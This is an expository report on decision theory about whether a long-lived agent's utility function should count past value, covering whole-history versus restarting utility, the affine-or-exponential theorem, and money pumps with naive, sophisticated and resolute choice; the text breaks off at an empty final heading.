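# Should a long-lived agent's utility count the past?

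## What the utility of a long-lived agent can count

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each way things might turn out, and an agent that follows the theory picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. In most textbook problems, the agent chooses only once. An agent that chooses for years also has a past containing good and bad outcomes, and whoever writes its utility function must decide whether those count. Economists usually leave them out. Ray, Vellodi and Wang (2017) observe in *Backward Discounting* that in the standard economic model of choice over time, people place weight only on current and future outcomes.

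Suppose an agent has lived a thousand good years, each worth one unit of value. It can have a hundred more such years for certain, or take a gamble with an even chance of 250 more and an even chance of none. Suppose also that its utility is the square root of total value, so each extra year adds less than the one before. If the agent counts only future years, the certain option has a utility of √100 = 10 and the gamble has an expected utility of ½√250 ≈ 7.9, so it declines the gamble. If it also counts the thousand years it has lived, the certain option has a utility of √1100 ≈ 33.17 and the gamble has an expected utility of ½√1250 + ½√1000 ≈ 33.49, so it accepts.

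The odds and the prizes are the same in both calculations. The answer flips once the agent has more than 56.25 good years behind it. (The square root does the work here. If utility were simply proportional to total value, the past would add the same thousand units to both options and drop out.)

### Terms and notation

An *outcome stream*, $x = (x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T)$, lists what happens to the agent at each time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry traces early models of this kind, with bundles of goods at each time, to Ramsey in 1928. The symbol $v_k$ denotes the value of what happens at time $k$, taken by itself.

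A *history* $h$ is everything that happens to the agent from its first moment to its last. If $t$ is the present, then $h = (x_{<t}, x_{\ge t})$, where $x_{<t}$ is the past and $x_{\ge t}$ is the future. Computer scientists often use the word more narrowly. For example, *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines a history as the record of actions, rewards and observations so far.

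*Utility* ranks histories, with $U(h) > U(h')$ when the agent prefers $h$ to $h'$. *Expected utility* extends the ranking to risky options, $\mathbb E[U] = \sum_i p_i\,U(h_i)$, where $p_i$ is the probability of history $h_i$. The *stock* is the value accumulated up to now, $S_t = v_1 + \dots + v_{t-1}$, and the value still to come is $F_t = v_t + \dots + v_T$. *Discounting* multiplies value by a weight that depends on when it occurs. Geometric discounting, the most common form, counts value at a later time $k$ as $\gamma^{k-t}v_k$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

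Adding up momentary values requires more than a ranking. Adding a constant to every $U(h)$ changes no choice, but adding one to every $v_k$ can if the options differ in how long the agent lives. *Aggregating utility across time*, an essay on this problem, compares a life of eleven stages worth 1 each with a life of one stage worth 10. The long life has the higher total, 11 to 10, but if 2 is subtracted from every stage, it has the lower total, −11 to 8. The thousand-year gamble has the same weakness because it is also a choice about the number of years, so its calculation is meaningless until someone specifies what a year worth zero is like. The essay avoids the problem by having utility express the agent's preferences between entire sequences instead of adding up stages. This report leaves that option open, since a utility function over histories need not be a function of a sum.

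### Four schemes

*Whole-history utility* is one fixed function over complete histories, which the agent uses at every time:

$$V_t = \mathbb E\,[\,U(x_{<t}, x_{\ge t})\,]$$

Here $V_t$ is the value the agent gives an option at time $t$, and $x_{<t}$ is settled by then. The function stays the same over time, but how much of the history the agent can still affect changes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis (2022)* likewise treats the passage of time as the past becoming certain. The square-root agent that accepted the gamble is a simple case, $U = f(S_t + F_t)$, where $f$ is the square root. The plain sum of reward over a lifespan is simpler still. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* offers this sum as the simplest reasonable measure of performance, but notes that it does not depend on whether the rewards come early or late.

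*Restarting utility* applies the same $f$ at each time to future value only, as if the stock were zero:

$$V_t = \mathbb E\,[\,f(F_t)\,]$$

Most work on reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which agents learn from rewards, uses a value of this form, with a linear $f$ and usually with discounting. Lattimore and Hutter sum rewards from the present step onward and remark that the weights on earlier steps never matter to their results. Those weights would matter if $f$ were curved. The square-root agent ranks lives by the root of their whole value in its first year, but by the root of what remains in its thousandth. The formula is the same in both years, but the rankings of complete histories differ, which is easy to miss when reading a specification.

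*Reduced weight on the past* lies between these two:

$$V_t = \mathbb E\Big[f\Big(\sum_{k<t} b(t-k)\,v_k + \sum_{k\ge t} d(k-t)\,v_k\Big)\Big]$$

The function $b$ gives the weight of past value and $d$ the weight of future value. With $d$ equal to 1 throughout, setting $b$ to 1 gives additive whole-history utility, and setting it to 0 gives restarting utility. Between these, the agent's choice can depend on the exact rate at which past value fades. If past value fades by 2% a year and future value keeps full weight, a thousand good years count for about 50 and the agent declines the gamble. At 1% a year, they count for about 100 and it accepts.

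Ray and colleagues work with a scheme of this kind. Their person, at date $t$ of a life of length $N$, discounts the past at a rate $\rho_b$ and the future at a rate $\rho_f$:

$$\int_0^t e^{-\rho_b(t-s)}u(c_s)\,ds + \int_t^N e^{-\rho_f(s-t)}u(c_s)\,ds$$

where $c_s$ is consumption at date $s$ and $u$ its momentary utility. They take up the obvious objection, that the past is sunk and cannot influence a decision. In this formula taken alone the objection holds, because the first integral is the same whatever the person does next. Their main reply is that people also care about their future selves, who will look back. A thirty-year-old who saves for retirement saves partly on behalf of a seventy-year-old, and to that seventy-year-old the years in between are past.

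The weights also shift as the person ages. With both rates at 2%, a person of thirty gives consumption at thirty a weight of 1 and consumption at forty a weight of 0.82. At forty, the same person gives consumption at thirty a weight of 0.82 and consumption at forty a weight of 1, and may well regret what they spent at thirty.

People seem to weight time unevenly in both directions. In *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, Callender (2022) distinguishes future discounting, the preference for pleasures that come sooner, from past discounting, which is related to future bias (the preference for pains to be in the past and pleasures in the future).

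The last scheme is *utility that changes with time for other reasons*, such as new tastes, a rewritten goal or discount weights that vary with the agent's age:

$$V_t = \mathbb E\,[\,U_t(x_{<t}, x_{\ge t})\,]$$

The subscript on $U$ makes this the general form of *time-indexed utility*, a family of utility functions in which each function is used for the choices made at one time. Whole-history utility is the special case in which all the functions are the same. If they differ, we have to specify which one governs a choice with lasting effects. *Universal agents and utility functions* describes three agents that use different functions for such choices: one pursues its current goals as though they would last, another tries to satisfy at each moment the function it will have at that moment, and a third tries to satisfy the function it will have at the end.

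### Past value and its present traces

An agent can follow any of the four schemes without ignoring its memories, skills or savings. These are facts about the present that affect what the agent can do and how good its coming years will be, so they enter through $F_t$ even when the stock does not. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory (2015)* gives a clear example, in which an agent with a fixed lifetime estimates, after any given history, how much reward a policy will still bring in. The agent uses the past as evidence about what will happen next, but does not include rewards already received in the estimate.

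Memory is the trace that causes the most confusion, because people enjoy it. Minardi and Savochkin (2019), in *Time for Memorable Consumption*, model a person whose well-being at each date is the utility of what she consumes then plus the utility of remembering what she consumed before. In the version they study most closely, her memory is a single number that depends on its previous value and her latest consumption. They call this number a stock, but it is not the stock $S_t$ defined above. It can fade, and a spectacular holiday can raise it more than a long run of pleasant afternoons.

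Memory also changes behaviour. In the savings example with a steady income, a consumer whose memories are above a certain reference level spends less than she otherwise would and gets part of her enjoyment from remembering. An agent with restarting utility would do the same, because the pleasure of remembering lies in the future.

To isolate past value, suppose two agents have the same skills, wealth and prospects, and no memories. Each learns its age from a reliable ledger. One has lived a thousand good years and the other fifty, but nothing in either agent's future depends on the ledger entry. If both are offered the gamble from the opening, both decline under restarting utility, and only the older one accepts under whole-history utility. A scheme counts past value if the ledger entry can change an agent's choice in a case like this, where it changes nothing the agent will go on to experience.

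Past events can matter in a way that no total captures. Minardi and Savochkin recall a case from the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother has one treat and is indifferent about which of her two children gets it. But if her son had a treat yesterday, she strictly prefers to give today's to her daughter. Her reason is fairness, which would still apply if everyone except her forgot yesterday's treat. Whole-history utility can express her preference, but an agent acting on it would have to record who had the last treat, not just the sum of treats so far.

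*Past and Future* (Ray, Vellodi and Wang, 2024) includes the memory of past consumption in what a person feels at the time, so the past affects well-being at each moment through something present. The 2017 formula, from an earlier version of the same work, can be read this way or as counting past value itself. A designer who borrows it should decide which reading is meant, since only the second gives weight to good years that have left no trace.

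### Plans, trades and changes of mind

An agent is *dynamically consistent* if it never prefers to depart from a plan it preferred earlier merely because time has passed. New information can properly change a plan. Suppose someone would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days. They are consistent if, thirty days later, they still prefer to wait the extra day. Lattimore and Hutter note that many people switch to the $100. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) states as an axiom that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions must match the preferences the agent will have tomorrow.

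A *money pump* is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that is certain to leave the agent worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a man who prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A. He pays a dollar for each of three swaps and ends up with his original computer and three dollars fewer. His preferences are circular but don't change over time. An agent with time-indexed utility might have an orderly ranking at every moment and still be open to a similar loss if its ranking changes between trades.

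An agent can deal with a coming change in its own preferences in three standard ways. One, *naive choice*, is to ignore the change. Pitis gives the example of an agent that values a day of play at 0.5 and a day of work at 0.3, but discounts play by half and work by a tenth for each day of delay. Working for ever scores 3.00, playing for ever scores 1.00, and playing today and then working for ever scores 3.20. So the agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the same calculation leads it to play again, so it ends up playing for ever and gets only 1.00. Pitis adds that to follow the best plan, the agent has to remember that it has already had its day of play.

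*Sophisticated choice* plans around an expected change in what the agent wants, as when Ulysses, who expects the Sirens' song to make him want to stay, has his crew tie him to the mast. *Resolute choice* keeps to the original plan despite the change, as Ulysses would if he sailed past untied and held his course. Whether resoluteness is rational is disputed, since it can mean acting against what one wants at the time. People seem to be resolute more often than sophisticated. In the experiment reported in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, most subjects were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few were sophisticated.

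Anyone choosing among the four schemes, or judging a scheme that someone else has chosen, has these questions to answer:

1. When does the past add the same amount to every option, so that leaving it out changes no choice?
2. Where it does make a difference, which plans will a restarting agent abandon, and what can others extract from it?
3. How can an agent carry its accumulated value from one decision to the next without storing its whole history?
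4. What should it do if it does not know how much value lies behind it?
5. Should the weight on value depend on the date, on the delay from now or on the agent's age?
6. Is there a good reason to prefer that a pain be over, even at the price of more pain in total?
7. When the utility function itself changes, which version should govern?
8. Can something the agent does now make its past better or worse?
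9. Which scheme is worth its cost, given the answers to the rest?

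## When the past can be left out without changing any choice

If an agent's utility is a sum over times, its past never changes a choice. This was true of the thousand-year gamble with utility proportional to total value, and it is equally true of $U(h) = \sum_j w_j v_j$, where the weight $w_j$ depends only on the date $j$. The agent can forget the terms for earlier dates, or be wrong about their sum by a million units, and still choose correctly. (This assumes that nothing the agent does now affects its past or gives it evidence about its past. A later section takes up cases where that fails.)

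The past can still be left out when returns diminish within each date. If an agent's utility is $\sqrt{c_1} + \sqrt{c_2} + \dots$, where $c_j$ is consumption at date $j$, each extra unit consumed at the same date adds less, but the terms for past dates still add up to a constant. The past starts to matter when utility is $\sqrt{c_1 + c_2 + \dots}$, where the root applies to the whole sum. A specification that mentions only "diminishing returns" could mean either.

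If an agent's utility increases with total value, past plus future, and the agent knows what each option will bring, it picks the option with the most future value, however much value it has already accumulated. The past can change its ranking of the options only when they are gambles.

### The condition on a utility of the total

Let utility be $U(s + x)$, where $s$ is the stock and $x$ is future value. The agent ranks gambles over $x$ by $\mathbb E[U(s+x)]$, and the stock is irrelevant if this ranking is the same for every $s$.

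To see what that requires, take two levels of future value, $x_0 < x_1$, and a level $x$ between them. At a stock of zero, there is exactly one probability $p$ at which the agent is indifferent between $x$ for certain and a gamble that pays $x_1$ with probability $p$ and $x_0$ otherwise:

$$p = \frac{U(x) - U(x_0)}{U(x_1) - U(x_0)}$$

If the stock is irrelevant, the agent must still be indifferent at the same $p$ after $s$ is added to all three outcomes. So

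$$\frac{U(s+x) - U(s+x_0)}{U(s+x_1) - U(s+x_0)} = \frac{U(x) - U(x_0)}{U(x_1) - U(x_0)}$$

and rearranging gives

$$U(s+x) = a(s)\,U(x) + b(s), \qquad a(s) = \frac{U(s+x_1) - U(s+x_0)}{U(x_1) - U(x_0)}$$

The factor $a(s)$ is positive because $U$ is increasing, and neither $a(s)$ nor $b(s)$ depends on $x$. Levels outside the interval give the same formula, with $x$ and one of the reference levels swapped. The condition is sufficient as well as necessary, because multiplying a utility function by a positive number and adding a constant leaves the preference order unchanged, as *Fluctuation theorems and expected utility hypothesis* (2023) notes in its summary of expected utility theory.

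A larger stock may shrink or stretch the agent's utility differences, but it must change all of them by the same factor. The square root breaks this rule. At a stock of zero, the first hundred units of future value add 10 to utility and the second hundred add 4.14. At a stock of 1000, they add 1.54 and 1.47. The first difference shrinks to about 15% of its original size and the second to about 36%, which is why the agent in the opening example could change its mind about the gamble.

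The same argument works when utility is not a function of a total. With the whole past in place of $s$, the requirement becomes $U(\text{past}, \text{future}) = a(\text{past})\,B(\text{future}) + b(\text{past})$ for some function $B$ of the future alone. Machina's mother, who wants today's treat to go to the child who missed out yesterday, cannot have a utility function of this form, because changing who got yesterday's treat reverses her ranking of today's options. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a related result. Under its axioms for preferences over trajectories, some optimal policy needs no memory, as long as the utility of an endless trajectory settles to a limit.

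### Why only affine and exponential functions meet it

Subtract a constant so that $U(0) = 0$. Setting $x = 0$ in the condition then gives $b(s) = U(s)$, so

$$U(s+x) = a(s)\,U(x) + U(s)$$

Swapping $s$ and $x$ leaves the left side unchanged, so it must leave the right side unchanged too. That gives $(a(s) - 1)\,U(x) = (a(x) - 1)\,U(s)$, so the ratio $(a(s)-1)/U(s)$ is the same number $c$ for every non-zero $s$. There are two cases.

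If $c = 0$, then $a(s) = 1$ throughout and $U(s+x) = U(s) + U(x)$. The only continuous functions with this property are straight lines through the origin.

If $c \neq 0$, then $a(s) = 1 + c\,U(s)$. Substituting this into the equation gives $a(s+x) = a(s)\,a(x)$. The continuous positive solutions are $a(s) = e^{\beta s}$, so $U(x) = (e^{\beta x} - 1)/c$.

Putting the constant back, the functions that meet the condition are $A + Bx$ and $A + Be^{\beta x}$. An agent with diminishing returns needs a negative $\beta$, and the usual way to write its utility is $1 - e^{-x/k}$, where $k$ is a scale measured in units of value. The stock then factors out:

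$$1 - e^{-(s+x)/k} = e^{-s/k}\left(1 - e^{-x/k}\right) + \left(1 - e^{-s/k}\right)$$

A proof by calculus shows what the two families have in common. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, consider an even chance of $h$ or nothing and write $\phi(h)$ for the sure amount that is worth as much. If the stock is irrelevant, $\phi(h)$ must be the right amount at every stock:

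$$\tfrac12\big(U(s) + U(s+h)\big) = U(s + \phi(h))$$

Differentiating twice with respect to $h$ and setting $h = 0$ gives $\tfrac14 U''(s) = \phi''(0)\,U'(s)$. So $U''/U'$ is constant, and the solutions are again straight lines and exponentials.

### Constant risk aversion

Economists call $-U''/U'$ the coefficient of absolute risk aversion. The measure divides by $U'$ because rescaling the utility function changes $U''$ but not the ratio. Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, related a measure of this kind to the premium a person would pay to avoid a risk. Toda's (2017) lecture note *Risk Aversion* cites that paper and a 1965 paper by Kenneth Arrow as the standard references. Johann Pfanzagl had proposed a form of the constancy condition in 1959.

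In this literature $s$ is usually wealth. Constant absolute risk aversion means that a person would pay the same premium to avoid a given gamble whether rich or poor. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) calls the requirement wealth invariance and treats its link to constant absolute risk aversion as well known. It also proves a less familiar version, in which an increasing utility function must belong to one of the same two families if the agent's choices stay the same whenever an independent mean-zero risk is added to every option. An exponential agent can therefore choose correctly while unsure of its stock, provided that uncertainty is independent of the gambles on offer.

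Constant absolute risk aversion is also the main reason people often call exponential utility unrealistic, according to *Retirement Wealth under Fixed Limits* (2017). That complaint is about money and applies only partly here, because a rich person can cover a loss from savings, while the stock $s$ in $U(s+x)$ may have left nothing to spend.

In a casino game analysed by Bäuerle and Rieder in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, a gambler plays a series of independent games, wins each with probability $p$, and chooses how much to stake at even money. If the gambler has exponential utility of final capital and unlimited credit, the best stake is $\tfrac{k}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ when $p$ is above one half. For $k = 80$ and $p = 0.6$, that is 16.2 units in every game, whatever the earlier results. With logarithmic utility, earlier results do change the stake, because the gambler bets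 a fraction $2p-1$ of current capital. For the same $p$, that is 20 units out of 100 or 200 out of 1000.

Without the credit, an exponential gambler with 10 units left cannot stake 16.2, so capital affects the choice by limiting which stakes are available. It does not change how the gambler ranks any two stakes they can afford.

### The same result in planning

The exponential criterion entered computer science and operations research through a 1972 paper by Howard and Matheson on *Markov decision processes*, models in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. For a general utility of total cost or reward, Bäuerle and Rieder have to add the running total to the state. With exponential utility they can drop it, because it only multiplies the whole calculation by a positive factor.

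Lepel and Barakat (2024) prove the converse as well in *Beyond Expected Returns*. For a continuous increasing utility of total reward, every such process has an optimal policy that ignores the running total if and only if the utility is affine or exponential. They credit this characterisation to Bäuerle and Rieder.

Marthe and colleagues consider a wider class of measures of total reward, not only expected utilities, and ask which of them *dynamic programming* can optimise exactly. This method works backward from the last step and picks the best action in each state without using the reward already collected. They find that, among continuous measures, it can exactly optimise only the mean, the exponential utilities, and measures that rank prospects in the same way as one of these.

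An agent that ranked gambles by their median outcome could ignore its stock too, since adding $s$ to every outcome adds $s$ to every median. Marthe and colleagues exclude medians for a different reason, which is that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble can reverse their order, so the backward calculation can fail. The restriction to affine and exponential functions therefore comes from requiring expected utility as well as ignoring the past. An agent that gives up expected utility has more ways to ignore the past, but loses this planning method.

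### Utility with an upper and a lower bound

Many designers want a *bounded utility*, which stays between a fixed minimum and maximum, so that a tiny chance of an enormous prize or disaster can't dominate a choice. If totals can rise and fall without limit, the past can be left out of a bounded utility without changing any choice only if that utility is constant.

The proof uses the utility gained by moving from $x$ to $x + h$, and does not require solving for $U$. According to the condition, raising the starting point by $s$ multiplies this gain by $a(s)$, and doing so $n$ times multiplies it by $a(s)^n$. If $a(s)$ is greater than 1, the gains grow without limit as the total rises. If it is less than 1, they grow without limit as the total falls. If $a(s)$ is 1 for every $s$, each further step of size $h$ adds the same amount, and enough steps will pass any bound. $U$ can therefore be bounded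 only if every gain is zero.

So if an agent's utility is bounded above and below, there is some gamble on which its decision depends on its stock. This leads to the Egyptology objection that such an agent's present choices depend on how much value existed in the remote past.

The exponential $1 - e^{-x/k}$ has an upper bound of 1 and no lower bound. If value can never be negative, the total never falls below zero, so the function stays between 0 and 1. Such an agent has bounded utility and can also ignore its past. If value can be negative, then with $k = 80$ a loss of 800 units has a utility of $1 - e^{10}$, or about −22,025, while no gain is worth more than 1. The agent will therefore turn down any gamble with more than about a 1 in 22,000 chance of losing 800, however large the prize.

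### Fifty for certain or an even chance of 180

An agent has the utility function $U(T) = T/(T+100)$ for positive totals $T$. The function rises from 0 towards 1 and equals one half at $T = 100$. The agent can choose between 50 units for certain and a gamble with equal chances of 180 units and nothing.

At a stock of 0, the sure option has a utility of $50/150 \approx 0.333$ and the gamble has an expected utility of $\tfrac12 \cdot 180/280 \approx 0.321$, so the agent takes the 50. At a stock of 1000, the sure option has a utility of $1050/1150 \approx 0.9130$ and the gamble has an expected utility of $\tfrac12(1000/1100 + 1180/1280) \approx 0.9155$, so the agent gambles.

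| Stock | Utility of 50 for certain | Expected utility of the gamble | Sure amount worth as much as the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3333 | 0.3214 | 47.4 | 50 for certain |
| 12.5 | 0.3846 | 0.3846 | 50.0 | indifferent |
| 100 | 0.6000 | 0.6184 | 62.1 | gamble |
| 1000 | 0.9130 | 0.9155 | 83.2 | gamble |

The sure amount in the fourth column is $90 - 8100/(s+190)$, where 90 is the mean of the gamble and 8100 its variance. The deduction for risk shrinks as the stock grows. Once the stock passes 12.5, the deduction is below 40 and the gamble is worth more than 50. A small stock is enough to change the decision here because the two options start out close in value. If the sure option were 95 units, the agent would take it at every stock, since the gamble is always worth less than 90.

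The exponential agent with $k = 80$ is a useful comparison because it starts in almost the same place. At a stock of 0, the sure option has a utility of 0.465 and the gamble 0.447, and the gamble is worth a sure 47.4 units. At a stock of 1000, the gamble is still worth 47.4 units, and the agent still takes the 50. All its utility differences have shrunk to under four millionths of their former size, but their order is the same. It is better to leave the stock out when programming this calculation, because at a stock of 3000, ordinary double-precision arithmetic would round both utilities to exactly 1, making them tie.

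If the same exponential agent discounts value by 2% a year from the start of its life, it has to know the date to choose, though still not its stock. After $n$ years, its total is $s + 0.98^n G$, where $G$ is future value discounted from the present. The stock factors out as before, but $0.98^n$ still multiplies $G$, so the agent chooses as if its utility had a scale of $80/0.98^n$. It prefers an even chance of 180 to a certain 50 once that scale exceeds about 87, so it takes the 50 if the offer comes after four years and gambles if it comes after five. If it instead restarted the same exponential each year and discounted from the present, it would always take the 50, which from year five on would depart from the ranking it had at the start.

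Bäuerle and Rieder's solution for discounted exponential utility therefore drops the running total but keeps the current discount weight. Researchers have studied this case less than the one in which the agent maximises a long-run average. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) reports no earlier work that uses dynamic programming to find the best stationary policy (one that ignores the date).

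### An experiment with and without memory

Lepel and Barakat test the effect of memory in a small simulation. Their paper is about *cumulative prospect theory*, a model of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point and distort probabilities. The simulation has three states and three actions. Every action in the first state leads to the second state and gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability. In the second state, the first action always gives +1, the second gives 0 or +3 with equal probability, and the third always gives 0.

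One experiment compared two kinds of policy. The first uses the state, the time and the reward accumulated so far, while the second uses only the state and the time. When the goal is to maximize the expected utility of total reward, some policy of the first kind is always optimal, so no other information about the past is needed. Over 20 runs, the policy that used accumulated reward did better under a utility that was neither affine nor exponential, but had no advantage under an exponential utility.

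A calculation with the paper's running example, a utility function from Kahneman and Tversky, shows how such an advantage can arise. A gain of $x$ is worth $x^{0.88}$ and a loss of $x$ is worth $-2.25\,x^{0.88}$, with zero as the reference point.

- After a first reward of −1, the sure +1 brings the total to 0, with a utility of 0. The risky action leads to −1 or 2 and has an expected utility of −0.20, so the sure action is better.
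- After a first reward of +1, the sure action brings the total to 2, with a utility of 1.84. The risky action leads to 1 or 4 and has an expected utility of 2.19, so the risky action is better.

An agent that remembers the first reward can play safe after a loss and take the risk after a gain, which gives it an expected utility of 1.10 over the two steps. Without memory, its best policy is to take the risk every time, which gives 0.99. An agent with utility $1 - e^{-x/k}$ doesn't need to remember the first reward, because it takes the risk after either reward if $k$ is above about 2.08 and after neither if $k$ is below that.

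The simulation agrees with the theorem, but it has only three states, so it is weak evidence about how much an agent would lose by forgetting the past in other environments. In Lepel and Barakat's simple simulations of financial trading and balancing a pendulum, policies without explicit memory performed well. For managing a household's electricity, they gave the policy only a few recent states. They also prove that an agent with exponential utility may still need to know its running total if it distorts probabilities, as prospect theory allows.

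## What goes wrong when utility restarts at each moment

Suppose an agent has the bounded utility function used earlier, $U(T) = T/(T+100)$, but at each time applies it only to value still to come. It is certain to receive 1000 units soon and another 50 after that. Before the 1000 arrives, it can give a trader 1 unit to swap the 50 for an even chance of 180 or nothing. After the 1000 arrives, but before the gamble is settled, it can give the trader 1 more unit to swap back.

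At the first offer everything still lies ahead. If the agent keeps the 50, its future total is 1050. If it swaps, its future total is 1179 or 999:

$$U(1050) \approx 0.9130, \qquad \tfrac12 U(1179) + \tfrac12 U(999) \approx 0.9154$$

So it pays for the gamble. At the second offer the 1000 is past, and the agent compares the gamble alone with 49 units for certain:

$$\tfrac12 U(180) + \tfrac12 U(0) \approx 0.3214, \qquad U(49) \approx 0.3289$$

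So it pays again and ends up with 1048 units. If it had refused both offers, it would have had 1050.

The agent learned nothing unexpected between the two offers. Its preference reversed only because the 1000 had moved into the past and $U$ is neither affine nor exponential. An agent with whole-history utility would also buy the gamble, but at the second offer it would compare 0.9154 with $U(1048) \approx 0.9129$ and keep the gamble.

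A loss of 2 units out of 1050 is small, but the trader could charge more. The agent would pay up to about 33 units for the first swap and about 2.6 for the second, leaving it with about 1014.

The pump works only if the agent's guaranteed future income falls below a certain level between the two offers. For this gamble the level is 12.5 units, which is also the stock at which the whole-history agent was indifferent, because guaranteed future income enters the calculation in the same way as stock already accumulated. For a choice between 500 units and an even chance of 1800, the level is 1025. A restarting agent with a long, secure future will therefore take on large gambles early and want to get out of them as its remaining income shrinks.

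### What the agent would pay to bind itself

Before the 1000 arrives, a restarting agent that thinks ahead can see that it will later sell the gamble. Suppose the later swap is free. An ordinary gamble is then worth nothing extra to it now, since it will end up with the 50 anyway. A gamble that it cannot swap back is worth the price $c$ at which

$$\tfrac12 U(1180 - c) + \tfrac12 U(1000 - c) = U(1050)$$

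The solution is $c \approx 33.0$. This entire amount is a payment for binding the agent's later self, because it buys only a guarantee that the gamble will stay in place.

If nobody sells such a guarantee, the agent can respond in the three ways described at the start of this report. The naive agent makes both swaps. The sophisticated agent works backward. It predicts that after the first swap it would pay to get rid of the gamble and end up with 1048, so it refuses the first swap. The resolute agent makes the first swap and then declines to swap back, even though its utility function at that moment ranks the 49 units higher.

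| How the agent chooses | Final total | Worth beforehand, as a certain total | Worth once the 1000 is past, as a certain amount still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1048 | 1048 | 49 |
| Sophisticated | 1050 | 1050 | 50 |
| Resolute | 999 or 1179, with equal chances | 1082.2 | 47.4 |

The sophisticated agent avoids the money pump, but judged by its initial preferences, it recovers only 2 of the 34 units by which the naive agent falls short of the resolute one. It has to give up a gamble it prefers because it can't trust itself to stick with that gamble.

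The resolute agent does best by the initial ranking and worst by the later one. If it made one plan at the first moment of its life and kept to it, it would choose exactly as an agent with whole-history utility would, because its whole history would still be ahead. But if it made a new plan in its thousandth year, its utility would restart from zero and leave out everything before then.

In *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, Lotito discusses an example with the same structure, which the economist Peter Hammond published in 1976. Someone is thinking of trying an addictive drug. Their first choice is to take it while it is harmless and then stop, their second is never to start, and their last is to become an addict. Once they have started, they will prefer to go on. The naive person becomes an addict, the sophisticated person never starts, and the resolute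 person takes the drug and stops as planned.

In Hammond's example the drug causes the preference to change, whereas the restarting agent's preference changes whatever the agent does. Lotito notes that Hammond set this distinction aside because what matters for planning is that preferences reverse. Some discount functions and a preference for pain to be past also produce reversals, and later sections cover both. The philosopher Tom Dougherty built another pump from the preference about pain.

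### Whether only what lies ahead should matter

A natural defence of the restarting agent is that the 1000 units are gone whatever it does, so it should consider only what it can still affect. Hammond has defended a principle that sounds very similar. He treats a decision problem as a tree, with branches for the agent's choices and for chance events, and argues that the agent should judge its options only by the consequences they can still lead to.

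The Allais paradox can be split into two stages. A person has an 11% chance of getting to choose between a million dollars for certain and a 10/11 chance of five million. If the choice doesn't arise, they get a million dollars in one version of the problem and nothing in the other. Many people plan to take the certain million in the first version and the gamble in the second.

But once someone reaches the choice, the options ahead are identical in both versions. If only those options matter, the person must choose the same way in both, and so will break one of the two plans. Lotito credits Howard Raiffa with making this argument in 1968.

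A person who looks only ahead can avoid breaking either plan only if their preference between two prospects stays the same when an equal chance of some third prospect is added to both. Decision theorists call this condition *independence*. In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, Hammond (1988) derives it from his principle and shows that an agent whose behaviour is also continuous must maximise expected utility.

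At every moment, the restarting agent maximises expected utility and so satisfies independence, but it still gets pumped. The reason is what Hammond means by a consequence. In *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, Hammond (1992) explains that each path through the tree has a history of relevant consequences, and he attaches a summary of that whole history to the end of the path. In the trader's tree, the path with both swaps ends in 1048, even after the first 1000 units have arrived.

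So an agent with whole-history utility obeys Hammond's principle. It considers only the endings it can still reach, but each ending includes the past. The restarting agent in effect relabels the endings as it goes, from 1048 to 49 and from 1050 to 50. It then behaves differently in the later part of the tree than it would choose to when looking at the whole tree. Hammond's consistency condition rules this out.

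The whole-history agent also doesn't commit the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people persist with a bad project because they have already spent money on it. The agent counts the 1000 units because they change how much a further unit adds, not because it is trying to recover or justify them.

Perea (2025), in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, follows Hammond in allowing a consequence to include everything the decision maker may care about. In Perea's example, someone has decided to walk out of an argument with a friend, and would slam the door only if they believed the friend would have started shouting had they stayed. Although the shouting never happens, their behaviour still counts as consequentialist if the description of the outcome includes what the friend would have done.

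### Machina's mother and her coin

Hammond's conclusion was controversial because it makes the common Allais choices look irrational. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, replied that a risk someone has already borne can properly affect what they choose next.

The mother from the first section, who is indifferent about which of her two children gets a treat, illustrates his point. In this version, she would rather toss a coin than choose a child herself. She tosses, and her daughter, Abigail, wins. She now strictly prefers to give the treat to Abigail. If she ignored the toss and looked only at the options ahead, she would have the same preferences as before it, so she would want to toss again, and then again after that.

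In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) accepts that the mother's preference seems rational but denies that it depends on branches of the decision tree that are no longer open. She cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her" are different outcomes. Once the outcomes include this difference, the mother can judge them by looking ahead.

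Without a limit on such redescriptions, any behaviour could be excused by describing its outcomes finely enough, so Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. The disagreement is then about which differences someone may rationally care about. For the agent in the trader's tree, the relevant difference is between 50 units on top of 1000 and 50 units on top of nothing. The agent treats these as different at the first offer, since it would refuse the gamble if the 1000 were not coming, but it no longer does so at the second.

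There is some experimental evidence that people who behave like the mother are not simply changing their minds. In the laboratory experiment reported in *When Fairness Isn't Fair*, the most common pattern was to choose the option with fair chances before a random draw and then switch to the option with a fair result afterward. These subjects could have been inconsistent over time, or they could have been consistent but cared about more than consequences. The experimenters tested these explanations by looking at whether subjects wanted to commit to a choice in advance and what they planned to do in each contingency. They found strong support for the second explanation.

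Whichever account of the mother is right, her case doesn't support the restarting agent. She can stick to her plan because she still considers a fact about the past, while the restarting agent ignores such a fact and so loses its reason for keeping the gamble.

### Whether a resolute agent is rational

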